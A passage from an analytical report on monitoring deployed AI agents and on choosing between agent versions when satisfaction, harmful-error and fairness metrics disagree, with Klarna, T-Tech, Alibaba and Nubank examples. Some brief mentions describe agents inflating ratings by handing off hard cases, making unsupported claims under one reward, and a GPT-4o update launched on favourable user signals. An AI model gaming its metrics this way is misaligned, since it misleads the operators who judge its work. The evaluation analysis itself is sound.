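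The update turned out to be an improvement. Drafts became more concise, and clinicians had less to restructure or delete. The alarm was statistically correct, but if a hospital had automatically reversed every update that triggered an alarm, it would have restored the worse scribe.

An operator can reduce such alarms by testing for a specific kind of deterioration. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses confidence sequences to raise an alarm when a deployed model's errors increase, rather than whenever its inputs change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a credit model still separates risky loans from safe ones. The test is designed to ignore a general rise or fall in defaults.

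### Ranking failures by severity

None of these methods determines which alarm staff should investigate first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting findings by their consequences, using four levels adapted from a US military safety standard.

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated processing and escalate |
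| Critical | The result is materially wrong or misses something significant | A person reviews it before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | The result is worse than it should be but usable | Check samples from time to time |
| Negligible | The effect is minimal | Handle automatically or defer |

They argue against averages because easy, common tasks dominate them. In their example, a system with 87% mean accuracy could be right on 95% of routine cases, which make up nine-tenths of the work, but on only 15% of the complex cases, where mistakes matter most. AMDM has a similar problem, because it also merges metrics before testing them.

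Boston and colleagues tested their approach on an agent that checks financial documents for auditors. They generated 120 sets of ten documents for fictional manufacturers and planted one error, such as a wrong total or date, in 100 of the sets. They also ran the agent on error-free versions of those 100 sets, for a total of 220 runs. The agent had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

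The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The ranking sent 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, a 43-fold reduction in the number to review. However, 220 of those 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden system files as missing documents. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that excluding those 220 leaves 23 to review, an even larger reduction of 445-fold. But the reduction is useful only if the right findings reach people.

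The experiment provides no evidence that the ranking finds serious mistakes in an agent's work. The severity level depended on which monitor had raised the finding, and all 23 came from a single monitor whose findings the researchers had labelled critical in advance. The monitors also failed to distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because the agent's own faults affected every run in the same way.

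It does provide good evidence for checking an agent against plain rules. A rule that compared extracted data with the source documents produced about 46 findings in every run, which exposed the invoice fault immediately. The number hardly varied, so AMDM would have learned to treat it as normal.

Severity ranking would probably work better if it used the details of each case instead of one label per monitor. A refund agent would set off the same monitor whether it paid the wrong customer $12 or $12,000, but the ranking could use the amount, which is already in the log.

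## Customer-service agents: choosing a version when the metrics disagree

Alarms can show that a live agent has got worse, but not which version to release when each is better on some metrics. Companies that automate customer service often face this choice. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced much of its human support with an AI assistant and later partly reversed that decision.

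In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, customers were resolving their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, describing the scores as "on par".

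In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again because, according to its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, citing Bloomberg). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). Klarna kept using the assistant, however, as Floyd March (2025) reported later that month in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. Klarna doesn't seem to have published newer figures for it. The assistant in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) appears to be a separate product for shopping and other errands.

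An AI agent can match human staff on customer satisfaction even when the quality of service has fallen. Suppose two-thirds of chats are easy, and human staff satisfy 90% of customers in easy chats and 75% in hard ones, for an average of 85%. An AI then takes over the easy chats and satisfies 75% of customers, while the staff still satisfy 75% in the hard ones. The AI and the staff now have equal scores, but overall satisfaction has fallen by ten points. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar chats to the AI and to people, and it isn't clear whether Klarna did this.

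Similarly, the technology chief of the Nordic bank Lunar says that 80% of customer sessions end without a human and that 70% of those get the top rating, a higher share than when people handled every session (Andersen, 2026, in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). But customers annoyed by the AI may have asked for a person, which would remove their sessions from the 80%.

### When "resolved" means that the customer left

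Companies often judge these agents by their resolution rate, which depends heavily on what counts as a resolution. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each one. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after it without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution", and it includes customers who give up in frustration. Under one setting, it also includes customers who ask for a person, are asked for more information and then stop replying.

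Intercom's agent, Fin, hands the chat to a person without charge if it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. But a user on Intercom's forum pointed out that the second check misses customers who email or phone instead (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026).

The resolution rate can also change because the supplier redefines it. Zendesk (2026), another supplier, separates "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where the agent handled the request without human involvement or follow-up. Its automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions until May 2026 and now counts both. If 1,000 conversations include 500 verified and 200 contained resolutions, the new definition raises the rate from 50% to 70%. Zendesk recalculates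 up to two years of past data, so the trend on its dashboard stays consistent, but a manager who compares the new figure with an old report would see a large improvement that came only from the new definition. Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions, which is a good reason to use the verified figure.

### Trials that measured more than satisfaction

Surveys could distinguish customers who were helped from those who gave up, but few people answer them. In a randomised trial at the company T-Tech, customers rated about one chat in ten. The trial, reported in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), compared a new AI agent with an older scripted bot over eight days, with about 17,600 chats for each. Both answered questions about a programme that rewards customers for inviting friends.

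| Metric | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer contacts the company again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| At least one error, in chats that experts reviewed | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Mean rating out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Chats that customers rated | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The agent closed more chats and made fewer errors, but ratings fell slightly. Stoianov and colleagues report that the fall wasn't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that satisfaction held steady, because with roughly 1,600 to 1,800 ratings for each version, the 95% interval for the change in negative ratings runs from about 1 point better to 4 points worse. The share of customers who left a rating also changed, so the two averages may come from different kinds of customers.

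The trial also shows that closing a chat is far from the same as solving a problem. If the first two rows are both shares of all chats, 80.8% and 39.8% add up to 120.6%, so in at least 20.6% of chats the agent closed the chat alone and the customer still came back. That is just over a quarter of the chats the agent closed alone, though some of those customers surely came back about something else.

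After launch, the share of chats closed without a human rose to between 84% and 88%, and the mean rating settled at about 4.1. Satisfaction was stable in the weeks after launch, as Stoianov and colleagues report, but clearly lower than in the trial. They caution that the mix of requests may have changed.

Ratings can also improve while resolution doesn't. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 human service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The company gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points. But it had no detectable effect on the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which is normally 38%. The study covers 2.56 million chats, so a lack of data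 probably doesn't explain why it found no effect.

Alibaba's best staff also did worse with the assistant, which the average did not show. Those in the top fifth by earlier ratings got lower ratings with it, and more of their customers contacted support again. They spent more time away from each chat and answered more slowly, which suggests that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

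There is much less evidence on how service differs between customers. T-Tech's trial covered one language, so it can't show whether some language groups got worse service. Klarna said its assistant communicated in more than 35 languages, but gave one satisfaction result for all of them.

### Two versions and three sample sizes

Suppose a company must choose between two versions of an agent, A and B. Version B satisfies more customers, but it makes more harmful errors, such as quoting a wrong repayment date that costs the customer a fee. With version B, satisfaction also differs more between speakers of the main language and a second group, who make up a tenth of users.

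| Metric | Version A | Version B | Chats needed per version | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 78% | 82% | 1,600 rated | 8 |
| Harmful errors | 0.10% | 0.16% | 57,000 reviewed | 29 |
| Satisfaction gap | 3 points | 6 points | 35,000 rated | 175 |

The sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting each difference if it is real (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false detection if it isn't. The last column assumes that each version handles 2,000 chats a day, customers rate a tenth of them and reviewers read every one. For a difference between two percentages, the formula is

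chats per version = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error level and power. For satisfaction, that is 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,600. For harmful errors, the difference is only 0.0006, and dividing by its square pushes the answer up to 57,000.

Detecting the change in the gap takes so many ratings because it compares four percentages, two of which come from the small group. Satisfaction is 78.3% in the main group and 75.3% in the small one under A, and 82.6% and 76.6% under B. The calculation divides each group's *p*(1 − *p*) by its share of users, 0.9 or 0.1, and adds the four results. The total is about 4.0, and 7.85 × 4.0 ÷ 0.03² is roughly 35,000.

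Reviewing chats is also slow. At five minutes a chat, reading 57,000 chats from each of the two versions would take 9,500 hours, so most companies would review far fewer.

The company may therefore choose a version on satisfaction alone. After eight days, it has its 1,600 ratings per version, and B is probably significantly ahead on satisfaction. If it has also reviewed 1,600 chats per version, it has less than a one in ten chance of detecting the rise in harmful errors, and about the same chance of detecting the wider gap. The report to management would show one significant improvement and two metrics with "no significant change". OpenAI similarly launched its April 2025 GPT-4o update on the strength of good user signals, despite a concern that nobody had measured.

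Even B's lead in satisfaction may only reflect who answers the survey. Suppose both versions satisfy 78% of customers, and 10% of each version's customers normally answer. If the rate among B's unhappy customers falls to 7.7%, its measured satisfaction rises to 82%. Its overall response rate would fall only to 9.5%, a smaller drop than the one in T-Tech's trial.

### A weighted score

The simplest way to combine the metrics is to take a weighted sum. Researchers who run online experiments call such a measure an overall evaluation criterion and recommend agreeing on it before the test starts.

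For every 10,000 chats, B satisfies 400 more customers and makes six more harmful errors, and its gap is three points wider. Let one harmful error count as much as *e* satisfied customers, and one extra point of gap as much as *g* satisfied customers per 10,000 chats. B wins if

400 > 6*e* + 3*g*

| Weight on one point of gap (*g*) | A wins if one harmful error outweighs more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 satisfied customers |
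| 50 | 42 satisfied customers |
| 100 | 17 satisfied customers |
| Above 133 | A wins even if errors count for nothing |

A manager who cares only about errors and satisfaction therefore has to decide whether one harmful error is worse than 67 dissatisfied customers. It probably is if the typical error costs someone $500, but probably not if the typical error is a wrong opening time.

The best argument for a weighted score is that every launch already trades some metrics against others, and explicit weights make people state how much of one they would give up for another and apply that rate consistently. Without weights, a team may accept a version that adds one harmful error for every 30 extra satisfied customers one month, then reject a version that adds one for every 100 the next. A weighted score also counts every improvement, however small.

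The best argument against adding the metrics together is that enough mildly pleased customers can outweigh any number of seriously harmed ones, and they are different people. At Klarna's early volume of 2.3 million chats a month, version B would satisfy 92,000 more customers and harm 1,380 more. Adding also requires that the trade-off between two goals not depend on the level of a third, as Keeney and Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). That may not hold here, because if the worse-served group also suffers most of the errors, a wide gap between groups matters more when errors are common.

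A combined score can also mislead if the metrics in it are flawed. In 2012 Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that made Bing's search results much worse. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A score based on those metrics would have rated the buggy version higher than the working one.

A score also does not reduce the amount of data needed. If one harmful error counts as much as 50 satisfied customers and reviewers read 16,000 chats per version, the margin of error on the difference in harmful errors is about eight per 10,000 chats. That is equivalent to 400 satisfied customers per 10,000 chats, as much as B's whole advantage.

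### Guardrails with limits

Under the second rule, the company picks the version with the highest satisfaction among those that stay within set limits. If the limits are 0.15% for harmful errors and five points for the gap, B exceeds both, so the company picks A. If they are 0.20% and seven points, both versions qualify and the company picks B.

Guardrail metrics are popular for good reasons. People can often agree that a harm rate is unacceptable even when they can't agree on how much extra customer satisfaction would justify a given amount of harm. The limits also stop a team from accepting too much harm in exchange for higher satisfaction, and the company can keep applying them after launch. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails at T-Tech for separate types of request.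 If one type breaches its limit, the system stops acting alone on those requests and goes back to suggesting actions to staff.

But a guardrail protects customers only if the company has enough data to enforce it. Many teams block a release only when a guardrail metric gets statistically significantly worse. With 1,600 reviews per version, B would pass that test more than nine times out of ten despite its extra errors. A version should instead pass only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the limit.

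Stoianov and colleagues' trial met that stricter standard. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed samples, and the upper limit of 1.6% was below the company's maximum of 5%. A few hundred reviews were enough because that maximum was lenient. With a maximum of 0.15%, even Version A, whose true rate is below that, would need roughly 33,000 reviews for an 80% chance of passing.

The strongest objection to guardrails is that a tiny difference can decide whether a version passes. A version with 0.149% harmful errors passes and one with 0.151% fails, however they compare on other metrics, and teams get no credit for going further below the limit. Teams may then let the rate rise over several releases, from 0.10% to 0.12% to 0.14%, without ever failing. Limits relative to the previous version are worse, because ten releases that each add a permitted 0.02 percentage points would triple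 A's error rate. Having many guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 40% chance of setting off at least one.

The guardrail on the gap would block B because B widens it, even though both groups rate B more highly. Satisfaction in the smaller group rises from 75.3% to 76.6%. A minimum satisfaction level for the worst-served group seems better, perhaps with a separate check on whether that group suffers more of the harmful errors.

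### A strict order of priority

The third rule is to rank the metrics and compare the versions on the most important one, moving to the next only if they tie. A wins if harmful errors are ranked first, and B wins if satisfaction is.

This rule makes most sense when the first metric counts something, such as deaths, that better results on the other metrics can't make up for. It needs no weights or limits, and nobody can use high ratings to justify deploying a harmful version.

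Measured rates almost never tie exactly, so satisfaction and fairness would hardly ever affect the choice. A version with 0.100% harmful errors would beat one with 0.101% even if it satisfied half as many customers. Followed strictly, the rule would favour an agent that passes every chat to a person, because that agent makes no errors of its own. Every launch would also have to wait for the metric that needs 57,000 reviews.

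The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the choices go round in a circle. Suppose differences in harmful errors of up to 0.02 points count as ties, and there are three versions:

| Version | Harmful errors | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100% | 78% |
| Second | 0.115% | 80% |
| Third | 0.130% | 82% |

The second version ties with the first on errors and beats it on satisfaction. The third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third, because their error rates differ by 0.03 points, too much to count as a tie. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of circle in 1969. A company that replaced its agent one release at a time would reach the third version without breaking its own rule. Comparing every version with a fixed limit avoids the circle, but turns the rule into a guardrail.

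For most customer-service agents, it is probably best to set a fixed limit on harmful errors and a fixed minimum satisfaction level for the worst-served group, then use a weighted score to choose among the versions that pass. The company should write down the limits and weights before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find weights that favour the version people already like.

### Looking for a third version

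All three rules apply only to the versions the company already has. A trade-off is real only if the company could not build a version that does better on one metric without doing worse on another. This is most likely when the versions differ by a single setting, such as how readily the agent hands a chat to a person.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents at the Latin American bank Nubank. According to the paper, satisfaction with the AI and the share of chats it completes alone usually conflict, because an agent can raise its ratings by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Yet in randomised tests of five agents, new versions raised satisfaction for all five and the share completed alone for four. The share completed alone rose most, by 29 percentage points, for an agent that answers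 questions about card deliveries, and its satisfaction score rose by 37 points. The agent's first version could only look things up or transfer the customer, while later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card. The two measures conflicted when the agent couldn't solve the problem, and the conflict mostly disappeared when it got the tools to do so. Such large gains are less likely for an agent that already has the tools it needs.

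In T-Tech's offline tests, Stoianov and colleagues first rewarded the agent only for including verified facts from past staff replies. It addressed the customer's need in 87% of cases, but a model grader flagged 77% of its answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. When they rewarded it only for avoiding unsupported claims, it addressed the need in 62% of cases and the grader flagged 25% of its answers. Changing the balance between the two rewards mostly improved one result while worsening the other.

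Replacing a general penalty for broken rules with specific checks worked better. The researchers based the checks on recurring mistakes in 674 answers that experts had reviewed. One check, for example, was whether the agent had left out when a bonus would arrive. The change raised the share of needs addressed from 60.5% to 70.5% and cut the share of flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The agent also answered more often. The trade-off was smaller but remained, as the agent still addressed fewer needs than the version rewarded only for including facts.

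The company choosing between A and B should therefore read B's harmful errors before deciding how much weight to give each metric. Suppose a fifth of chats concern payments, and all of B's extra errors occur there. Using A for payments and B for everything else would keep harmful errors at 0.10% and, if B's satisfaction advantage is the same on every topic, raise satisfaction to about 81%. The gap between languages would still be more than five points and would need a separate fix, such as better help pages in the second language. If that fix brought the gap below three points, the combined version would beat A on satisfaction and fairness without making more harmful errors.

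If B's extra errors are instead spread evenly over all topics, dividing the work this way gains nothing. Giving each version half the chats at random would produce 80% satisfaction and 0.13% harmful errors, the average of the two versions. Any pattern in the errors also has to appear again in new chats, because B would make only about 26 harmful errors in 16,000 reviewed chats, and with so few, a topic can easily look dangerous by chance.
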